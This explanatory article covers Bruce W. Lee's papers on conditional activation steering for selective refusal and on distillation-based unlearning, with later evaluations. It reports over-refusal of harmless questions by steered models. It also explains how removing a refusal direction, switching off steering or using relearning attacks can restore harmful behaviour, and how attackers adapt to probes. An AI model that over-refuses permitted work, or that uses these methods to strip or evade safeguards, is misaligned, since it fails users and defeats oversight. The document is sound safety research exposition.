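# Bruce W. Lee on Conditional Activation Steering and Robust Unlearning

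## Who Bruce W. Lee is and the ideas his research uses

Bruce W. Lee is an AI safety researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who works on keeping large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from doing harm. Two papers form the core of that work. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a collaboration with IBM Research, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made models refuse only chosen kinds of request without retraining them. It was a spotlight paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove an unwanted ability from a model entirely. They found that the ability is hard to bring back after an untrained model learns to copy the outputs of a model that suppresses it. That paper appeared the same year at NeurIPS, another large conference.

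The unlearning paper came out of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which matches new researchers with mentors and runs each cohort for twelve weeks in Berkeley, California. The team worked in the winter 2024–25 cohort under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud. Cloud suggested combining distillation with unlearning, and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler got the first positive results. Lee framed and ran most of the experiments in the final paper, except those on weapons-related knowledge, which Addie Foote ran. Lee's other papers cover a fairly wide range of topics. Csauthors.net lists at least 19 papers by him from 2020 to 2025, including *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays* (2024) and *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in AI models on which he was one of eleven authors. Rankdblp also lists a 2026 paper by Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek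 Korbak on training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour.

### Weights and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and combines the result with its input, so later layers build on earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process for the next.

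The list of numbers at a given layer is the model's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. In Meta's Llama 2, this list has 4,096 entries, according to the forum version of *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights, which are the numbers the layers use to compute them, stay the same. The weights hold what the model learned in training.

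Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small, specially chosen set of examples. The training program calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the examples. It then works out which way to shift each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all of them slightly. Each round of shifting is a step, and the learning rate sets how large the shifts are. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's weights, and the changes last until somebody trains it again.

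### Activation steering and the refusal direction

Someone who wants a model to behave differently can change its weights, but can also rewrite the prompt, alter the way the model picks its next token, or reach into the computation while it runs. Activation steering takes this last route. In its simplest form, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023 under the name activation addition, it comes down to one line:

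h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is a list of numbers of the same length, called a steering vector, and α is a number that sets how strongly v changes the activation. The layers above receive h′ instead of h and otherwise work as usual. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, 1), v = (−1, 3) and α = 0.5, then h′ would be (1.5, 2.5).

The hard part is finding a useful v. The usual method is to run the model on examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, record the activations at the same layer, and subtract the second set from the first. What the two sets share largely cancels out, and what remains ideally points towards the behaviour. Activation addition needs no training and works from a single pair of examples. Turner and colleagues report in their abstract that it can control properties such as topic and sentiment while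 preserving performance on unrelated tasks. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the strength, and in Lee's steering work, as in other work in the area, they searched for these by hand.

(The Turner of activation addition is the same Alex Turner who later co-led Lee's team at MATS, so the two halves of Lee's research share some ancestry.)

Steering works well on refusal, which chat models are trained to do when they receive harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely governs whether it refuses, whether the request concerns weapons, fraud or something else. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a steering vector is an arrow in that space. Moving activations along the refusal direction makes the model decline requests it would otherwise answer, and removing their component in that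 direction makes it answer requests it would otherwise decline.

A developer can use the finding to make a model more cautious with little effort, but anyone else with access to the activations can use it just as easily to make the model less cautious. The formula also ignores what the prompt is asking for, so the same push is applied to every request. When a developer uses it to increase caution, the model therefore refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless questions, as the forum version of Lee's steering paper points out. Lee and the IBM group set out to fix this indiscriminate refusal.

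### Unlearning and relearning attacks

Steering leaves the weights as they were. Unlearning is the attempt to change them, so that a model loses something it has already learned.

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, and much of the early interest came from privacy. If a person asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on that data should lose its influence too, preferably without the expense of retraining from scratch. In this setting, the training data is divided into records to forget and records to keep, and the ideal result is the model that would have come from training only on the records to keep.

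Safety researchers borrowed the term "unlearning" but apply it mainly to capabilities, such as knowing how to develop a cyberweapon, rather than to particular records. A model may have learned such a capability from many documents, so the forget set is a collection of examples that display the unwanted capability, and the retain set is a collection of examples that display the capabilities worth keeping. Neither set has to be taken from the training data. Lee and colleagues use "unlearning" in this sense.

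The gold standard for keeping a dangerous capability out of a model is to filter the dangerous material out of its training data. Researchers call a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data an oracle model. But the material is hard to find in a corpus far too large to read, and any mistake shows up only after an expensive training run. The more common approach is to train the finished model to refuse requests for dangerous material. This works on straightforward requests, but the model keeps the capability, and a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring it out.

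Unlearning promises something like the result of filtering at something like the price of fine-tuning. One standard method, gradient difference, shows how it goes. It fine-tunes the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

L_forget is the model's loss on the forget set, and L_retain is its loss on the retain set. Because L subtracts L_forget, lowering L means predicting the forget set badly and the retain set well. The hope is that after training, the model does poorly on questions about the forbidden subject and about as well as before on everything else.

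A model that fails those questions may still need only a little training to answer them. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on forget-set data and measure how fast the capability returns. The attack simulates what an adversary could do with a model whose weights are public. Its outcome depends on the settings, above all the learning rate, so Lee and colleagues run it several times with different settings and use the result from the run that recovers the most.

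Existing methods were already doing badly on this kind of test before Lee's team started. Lee and colleagues cite a run of papers to that effect, including Lynch and colleagues' *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and Łucki and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, both from 2024. The shared finding is that a few steps of fine-tuning restore capabilities that unlearning had supposedly taken away. Deeb and Roger put the suspicion into a title the same year: *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

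Recovery alone doesn't settle that question, because any capable model fine-tuned on enough chemistry will learn some, whether or not it knew any before. A better test is how quickly the unlearned model recovers compared with the oracle model, which has to learn the subject for the first time. If the unlearned model is much faster, its weights must still contain something that helps it. Lee (2025) gives a similar explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay on the project. He writes that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the structure behind the capability survives and fine-tuning only has to reconnect it. He offers this as a way of thinking that fits the evidence, and says he has no formal argument that it must be true.

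### Distillation and KL divergence

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies mostly use it to save money, because a small student can learn to do much of what a large teacher does and costs far less to run.

Distillation differs from ordinary training in what the student learns from. For the text "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training supplies only the token that actually came next in the document, say "Canberra". A teacher supplies probabilities for all the possible next tokens, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and the rest spread over thousands of others. The student is trained to match all these probabilities at every position in a large body of text. This gives it more information than the single token would, because it also learns how likely the teacher rates the alternatives. The student has no access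 to the teacher's weights.

Matching needs a measure of mismatch, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher's probabilities p and a student's probabilities q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible token x. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The teacher is undecided between them, p = (0.5, 0.5), and the student strongly favours one, q = (0.9, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), about −0.29. The second contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.80. The total is about 0.51 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Nearly all the trouble comes from the second token, to which the teacher gives an even chance and the student hardly any. Training moves the student's weights so as to shrink this number, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are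 identical.

The order of p and q matters, and swapping them in the example gives about 0.37. Lee and colleagues use the version above, with the teacher first, which penalizes the student most for assigning low probability to something the teacher assigns high probability.

KL divergence compares only models' outputs. Two models can have a KL divergence close to zero on every text tested and still compute their outputs differently, with quite different weights.

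### Suppression and removal

All of Lee's work on unlearning depends on that difference between what a model does and what its weights would let it do. A capability is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but the weights still support it, and gone if the weights no longer support it either.

The forum post that accompanied *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a teacher who pretends not to know algebra. Quizzing the teacher won't help much, because a good pretender gives the same blank answers as someone who never studied the subject. A relearning attack is like a refresher course, in which the pretender would pick up algebra much faster than the person who never studied it.

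Activation steering can only suppress a behaviour, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the added vector and get the old behaviour back. Suppression may be acceptable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets the public send only text, though users do find prompts that get around a model's restrictions. It is hardly a barrier when the weights are free to download. Lee's interest in removal starts from this weakness. In the essay, he describes safety as several layers of defence, and unlearning is appealing as a layer because nobody can draw out an ability the model no longer has.

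But removal is much harder to demonstrate than suppression. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it has a capability, so the evidence for removal is indirect. Researchers try to bring the capability back and find that it returns no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. This result covers only the attacks they tried. Lee's team tested only fine-tuning attacks, which the unlearning literature regards as the strongest kind, and the forum post acknowledges that another way of eliciting the capability might work better.

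## 2024: making a model refuse only chosen kinds of request

Lee and colleagues measured how indiscriminate plain refusal steering is, using a small version of Qwen 1.5 Chat, an open chat model. Without steering, the model refused 46% of harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. With a refusal vector added, it refused every harmful prompt and 96% of the harmless ones. For example, it declined to name two countries that use the euro.

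Their remedy, conditional activation steering (CAST), checks each prompt before steering the model. CAST keeps the usual steering vector, which the paper calls the behaviour vector, and adds a condition vector that represents a category of prompt. While the model processes a prompt, CAST compares the model's activation with the condition vector. It adds the behaviour vector only if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

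### Finding the two vectors

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For refusal, the team took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests, and attached 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a willing answer, which made 10,000 pairs. The two examples in each pair contain the same request and differ only in the opening words of the response. For instance, "Explain dark matter" might be followed by "Sorry I can't" in one example and "Sure! Let me" in the other.

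For the condition "harmful", the team started from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that sorts harmful requests into 45 categories. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 90 new prompts for each category, 4,050 in all. The team paired each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca.

The model then reads all the examples while the researchers record its activations at each layer. For refusal they average the activations over the tokens of the opening, and for the condition they average over the whole prompt. Each example thus becomes a single point. The researchers subtract the mean of all the points, which centres the cloud on zero, and run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the cloud spreads out most. That direction, the first principal component, is the vector for the layer:

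vector_l = PCA(H⁺_l − μ_l, H⁻_l − μ_l)

Here H⁺_l and H⁻_l are the activations at layer l for the two kinds of example, and μ_l is their overall mean.

If the two groups lie far apart, the cloud is longest along the line between them, and the component points from one group to the other. But PCA ignores which group an example belongs to, so this isn't guaranteed. If the prompts varied more in length than in harmfulness, the component could track length instead. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over whole prompts can introduce this kind of bias.

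The condition vector also needs a layer at which to check, a similarity threshold, and a choice of whether to steer above or below that threshold. A grid search tries the combinations over the first half of the model's layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the selected combination was layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. For Zephyr, it was layer 2 and a similarity above 0.558. Settings found for one model are therefore little use on another, and the paper describes the method as highly sensitive to them. Most of the experiments take under an hour to replicate, and the grid search takes up most of that time.

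### The steering rule

The complete rule is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

As in plain steering, h is the activation, v the behaviour vector and α its strength. The condition vector is c, and proj_c h, the part of h that lies along c, equals (c·h / c·c) c. The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The function f equals 1 when the similarity is on the chosen side of the threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

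The similarity term is simpler than it looks. The dot product of h with its projection is (c·h)²/|c|², and the length of the projection is |c·h|/|c|. So

sim(h, proj_c h) = [(c·h)² / |c|²] ÷ [|h| · |c·h| / |c|] = |c·h| / (|h| |c|)

which is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The score depends on how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector. The length of the activation makes no difference, and neither does whether it points along c or directly against it.

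Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, c = (1, 0), and CAST steers any activation that scores above 0.5. For h = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the projection onto c is (3, 0), so the score is 3/5 = 0.6 and CAST steers it. For h = (1, 4), the length is √17, about 4.12, so the score is 1/4.12 ≈ 0.24 and CAST does not steer it. An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, so CAST steers it too.

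In practice, the team also applies tanh to every entry of the projection before comparing, "for more predictable behavior". Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. It doesn't change the score in the example above, because the projection has only one non-zero entry and so keeps its direction. With a real condition vector, the projection has thousands of entries, and squeezing the large ones can turn it away from c, so the score is then only roughly the absolute cosine.

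CAST checks the prompt at an early layer and steers the model at later ones, which the formula doesn't fully show. On Hermes 2 Pro, it checks at layer 7 and adds refusal vectors at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. The check runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds the refusal vectors for every token of the answer. Checking only once takes little extra compute, but it misses answers that turn harmful halfway through after an innocent-looking prompt.

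### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, plain steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, plain steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
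| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

With CAST, models refuse fewer harmful prompts than with plain steering, but they again answer nearly all the harmless ones. The increase in refusals of harmful prompts is small only for the largest model, which already refused four in five. NeuralDaredevil's developer had deliberately removed its refusal behaviour, and CAST restored most of it without any training.

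For comparison, the team ran the same prompts through two of Meta's safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%. The small Qwen model with CAST refused more harmful prompts than either. The comparison is rough because, as the team notes, Meta may have trained its models on a different list of harms.

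The reported refusal rates may also be too high. The team counted an answer as a refusal if a small classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A model that complied with a harmful request but used the word "violence" would therefore count as having refused. The same rule applied to the unsteered models, so it is unlikely to explain the jump from 19% to 83%.

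The paper calls the harmful test prompts "unseen", but they may have been easier than that suggests. According to the appendix, Mixtral produced the training prompts as variations on each prompt in Sorry-Bench, and the 4,050 training prompts are exactly nine times the 450 test prompts. If the test prompts are the Sorry-Bench originals, the condition vector came from variations on the test prompts.

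CAST stops improving after relatively few training examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on distinctions the model already makes rather than teaching it new ones. This is convenient for someone who has few examples, but a larger dataset probably won't make CAST work well on a category that the model represents poorly.

### Combining and reversing conditions

Many developers want a narrower condition for refusal than "harmful". To create such conditions, the team had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and "Write three actions for a heist" in the crime-planning version. Because the versions share a sentence pattern, a condition vector has to distinguish them by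 subject. For each category, the team used 700 prompts as positive examples and 3,500 from the other categories, including the original harmless prompts, as negative examples. They kept 500 per category for testing.

Developers can join conditions with "or". If a model should refuse both hate speech and legal questions, the switch f becomes 1 when either similarity passes its own threshold. Each condition can also have its own layer. The team used rules like this to make Llama 3.1 refuse legal and health questions, in addition to the crime and hate speech it already refused, while still answering ordinary prompts. IBM's open-source activation-steering library lets users write such rules in the form "if C1 then B1", where C1 is a condition and B1 a behaviour.

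Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category. A company building a health assistant therefore needs only a condition for health, not a list of every subject the assistant should avoid. This also worked on subjects absent from the training examples, such as gambling and malware.

Confining a model to one subject worked better for some subjects than for others. A model confined to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than one confined to legal opinions. The team used a separate language model to measure how far apart the categories are in meaning, and found that confinement worked better for more distinct categories. This makes sense for a method that separates prompts with a single threshold. Legal questions overlap with questions about crime or money, so any threshold probably puts some prompts on the wrong side.

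Subtracting the behaviour vector removes refusal, so a developer can also write rules that make a model more willing to answer. However, Lee and colleagues found that combining these with rules that add refusal can weaken the added refusals, because some of their conditions conflict.

Lee and colleagues also argue that prompting is a poor substitute for CAST. In most of the categories they tested, CAST beat a baseline prompt that told the model which subject to answer and which to refuse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, give a reason to doubt that this holds in general. They compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour on two Gemma 2 models and found no activation steering method that was more effective than prompting without also causing more side effects. They didn't include CAST, and their task was to make models express a given concept, which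 is different from refusing a given subject. But their prompting baseline was stronger than a fixed instruction, because a language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept.

### Later tests

The original experiments, including those in the appendices, do not test prompts written to evade the check, although a safety measure is mainly meant to stop users who write such prompts. Language models wrote much of the data. The models tested all date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters.

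Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, filled part of this gap by testing CAST against seven kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. CAST raised the average share of failed attacks from 48% to 81% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 67% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 2 9B. So the condition vector catches many disguised requests, although CAST made no difference against one attack on the Qwen model. In a separate experiment, they used an attack with full access to the steering method, but they didn't try it on CAST, so the paper doesn't show how well CAST resists someone who knows the condition vector.

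Their other, more damaging finding is that all three models scored 0% with CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. Without it, they had solved 44% to 67% of MATH and 79% to 96% of GSM8K. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the similarity scores for Llama, most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. A likely reason is that the grid search only selected settings that separated harmful requests from everyday instructions. Mathematics problems don't closely resemble either, so they could fall on either side.

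Sheng and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and another study found a less severe effect. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found that CAST lowered four models' scores by between 0.07 and 3.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers mathematics among many other subjects. The collapse in mathematics therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up the condition. Developers may be able to avoid it, but they could also make the same mistake without noticing.

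The main experiment in *PatchBench* is a harder test of selectivity than the original experiment. For each model, Canesse and colleagues collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Around each prompt they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours copied the harmful prompt's structure, and the other half copied its key words. CAST made the models refuse between 58.5% and 82.5% of the harmful prompts, up from between 18% and 40%. But the share of harmless neighbours that the model didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.8% to 76.8% on Gemma 3 4B. Plain steering lowered that share further, to 47.8% and 28.4%.

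These results are consistent with Lee's because the prompts differ. CAST easily separates harmful requests from clearly harmless ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. It does much less well on harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as those a nurse might ask about overdoses or a novelist about poisons. These are the people an overcautious model annoys most. The problem barely shows up on MMLU, where the same Llama model lost 0.07 points.

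### Where CAST stands now

Most successors still steer selectively but replace CAST's on/off switch. *AlphaSteer* changes the activation h to h′ = h + λΔh, where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. The researchers choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The size of the push therefore depends on the activation, and no threshold is needed. In the *PatchBench* comparison, AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both harmful prompts and harmless neighbours, on all four models. However, it lowered two models' MMLU scores by about ten points, while CAST lowered none by more than 3.4.

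*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also varies the strength of the steering. In its experiments on toxic language, CAST's all-or-nothing trigger often failed to fire, so increasing the strength had little effect. CAST did better on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 1.5 billion, perhaps because larger models represent the relevant categories more clearly. If so, most of these tests may understate how well CAST works, because they used small models. None of these papers tests it on a leading model of 2026.

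Other researchers have changed what happens after the check. *ALTSTEER* (2026) guides the model towards a constructive alternative instead of CAST's flat refusal, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) changes the weights so that selective refusal needs no intervention while the model runs. CAST has also become a standard baseline, for example in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026). *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) includes CAST's similarity check as one of three standard settings in its benchmark. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026) uses conditional steering and expressly claims no novelty for it.

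Steering can also weaken refusal, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), and anyone who holds a model's weights can switch CAST off. The weakening may be avoidable when it is an accident. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed a single component from vectors meant for other purposes and brought the success rate of jailbreaks back close to or below the unsteered level on three models, while largely keeping the intended effect. (They call their method CAST as well, but it has nothing to do with Lee's.)

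The check is the half of CAST that has a close counterpart in commercial use, the activation probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags a prompt if its score passes a threshold. It does the same job as a condition vector, but developers train it directly on labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini. Developers can respond to a flagged prompt however they like, including by steering the model.

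Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. They can also pass difficult cases to a better classifier, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends. In the Gemini work, a probe that passed fewer than 10% of prompts to a language model missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. CAST has no second check, so it steers at full strength even when a prompt is just past the threshold.

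These better-trained checks share some of CAST's weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a problem similar to CAST's trouble with mathematics. New probe designs and more varied training data improved performance on long prompts, but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

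## 2025: removing a capability by distilling into a new model

CAST does not change a model's weights. In their unlearning paper, Lee and colleagues tried to change the weights so thoroughly that a capability would be hard to recover even for someone who could retrain the model. They first tested whether a change in behaviour guarantees this, and found that it guarantees very little. They then trained a new model to copy an unlearned one, looked for a way to get the same effect with less compute, and tested that method on weapons-related knowledge.

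### Matching a model that never learned

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model so that its outputs resemble those of an oracle model. If such a model relearns quickly, it may be because the match was poor. Alex Cloud suggested testing what happens when the match is nearly perfect. This requires a real oracle to copy, so the team trained one, which is practical only for small models.

The language experiment tested removing a model's Korean while keeping its English. It used models with 100 million parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemma 2. The reference model, the one that had to unlearn Korean, was trained on a billion tokens of each language. The oracle was trained only on the English tokens.

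The arithmetic experiment used models with 300 million weights. The reference model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. For the oracle, the team replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

In each setting, the team then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, with KL divergence as the loss. One student started as the reference model and the other started from random weights. Both trained on the full mixture of data, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, but they learned to reproduce the oracle's predictions for it. The divergence fell close to zero for both, so the students and the oracle had almost identical outputs, although only the student that started as the reference model had ever been good at Korean or multiplication.

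The team then ran a relearning attack on all three. Each attack lasted 500 steps and used about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic data. The team repeated it at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and every five steps took the best score that any of the ten runs had reached. This makes the attack stronger than any single run, because the best learning rate after 20 steps may not be the best after 400.

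The student that started as the reference model recovered the capability quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate, so the result doesn't depend on picking the strongest attack.

The two students shared a teacher and training data, produced nearly the same outputs and faced the same attack. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster student's weights must have retained something that didn't show in its outputs. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee calls this the key experiment to understand.

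The result suggests that a better training objective for the outputs would not fix unlearning. Such an objective could at best make a model behave like the oracle. The model in this experiment already did, and a short round of fine-tuning still brought the capability back.

### Copying an unlearned model

The student that started from random weights was robust, but it needed an oracle to copy, and training an oracle requires the perfectly filtered data that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. The team therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. In this procedure, called Unlearn-and-Distill, a standard method first suppresses the capability, and then a randomly initialised student of the same size learns to match the suppressed model's outputs.

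The team tried three methods for the first step:

- GradDiff is the gradient difference method described earlier.
- MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set, while training it normally on the retain set.
- RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, trains the weights so that forget-set text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations for retain-set text stay close to what they were.

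These methods can appear to work very well. After 100 steps of MaxEnt, the language model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English had barely moved, from 4.94 to 4.99. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would produce a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the model was doing little better on Korean than picking tokens at random. GradDiff took the Korean loss above 30, far worse than random, which means the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

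In the second step, the student trained on the same data as the original model, for the same number of steps. This data needed no filtering because the teacher's predictions on Korean text, which the student learned to copy, were close to uniform and contained almost nothing about Korean. Only the unlearning step needed labelled examples. In the language experiment, these came to less than 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering would have required labelling all of it.

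The team ran the 500-step attack again at the same ten learning rates. With all three methods and in both settings, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied. In some cases its progress was close to that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student was also slower when the team averaged over the learning rates instead of using the one that worked best for the attacker.

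"Slowly" is relative, however, since Lee has said that even the oracle, which had no multiplication or division problems in its original training, reaches about 50% on them under this attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the general point that having little information about a subject in the released weights can't by itself guarantee that fine-tuning will restore it slowly. A guarantee would also have to limit how the attack's training proceeds. Unlearn-and-Distill has no such guarantee, and the evidence for it is a comparison with the oracle.

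The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. Before unlearning, the model scored about 87% both on multiplication and division, which unlearning was meant to remove, and on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to preserve. MaxEnt cut the first to 1.3% and left the second at about 80%. RMU did worse on both, at 6.8% and 62%. Distillation still made the RMU model considerably harder to retrain, but it helped less than with the other methods.

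Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the result depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. That is plausible, since the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities, and distillation leaves behind only what those probabilities don't express. If the teacher still gives the right answer to 7 × 8 a noticeably higher probability than most wrong ones, the student can pick up some multiplication, even when the teacher's top answer is wrong.

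### Damaging the old model instead of starting again

Unlearn-and-Distill costs about as many training steps as making the original model. The team's cheaper alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), keeps part of the old model. After unlearning, it makes a copy of the model, damages all the weights in the copy, and then repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged version. The formula for the damage is

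θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight in the unlearned model and θ′ is the same weight after the damage. N is a random number of the kind used to initialise new models. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise.

For a weight θ = 0.5, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2, the old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, so θ′ is 0.212. Nearly all the change comes from shrinking the weight.

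At α = 0 the weights don't change, and the result is ordinary unlearning. When α and β are both 1, none of the old weights remain, and the result is Unlearn-and-Distill. With settings in between, a developer can choose how much compute to use for robustness.

To find out what each setting buys, the team started from the MaxEnt models, fixed β at 0.1 and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. They distilled each damaged copy until it had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it had gone through the whole of the original training data once. They scored robustness as

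robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is a model's performance on the forbidden subject after the relearning attack. Suppose that an attack brings the unlearned model back to 90% accuracy, the model trained on filtered data to 50%, and the UNDO model to 60%. The score is then (60 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.75, so UNDO has covered three-quarters of the distance to data filtering.

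Robustness and the amount of training needed for the repair both rose with α. In the language experiment, the two rose roughly in proportion, and even α = 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower. Arithmetic needed more damage, and robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the original training data for language and about 20% for arithmetic.

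The size of the noise mattered much less. In a separate set of language runs with β between 0.05 and 1, extra noise helped mainly at α = 0.1, and values of β below 1 generally worked as well as 1 or better. This is a little surprising, because shrinking every weight by the same factor keeps their proportions intact and may preserve some of the old structure. Whatever survives is evidently less useful to an attacker.

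At its strongest setting, as Lee and colleagues report in the abstract of the published NeurIPS version, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data. The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, and it flatters UNDO somewhat. Each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb this adds about a third to the cost of a step when teacher and student are the same size, which would use up most of the saving. The saving in labelling is much larger and doesn't depend on this. (Whether filtering really needs so many labels is disputed.)

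### Comparison with other robust methods

Other researchers had already designed unlearning methods to withstand relearning, and the team compared UNDO with three of them:

- SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the loss, so that a few steps of fine-tuning should achieve less.
- RepNoise (representation noising) adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forbidden material.
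- UNDIAL also uses distillation, but it doesn't damage the weights first.

UNDIAL is the most informative of the three, because it comes closest to UNDO without the noise step.

The team measured every method before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning, and after 500. They used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for UNDO. GradDiff and MaxEnt looked good before the attack but deteriorated quickly once it began. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect under the stronger attacks. UNDO held up better at every attack strength and came close to data filtering in both language and arithmetic. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports similar results for SAM, with small and inconsistent gains.

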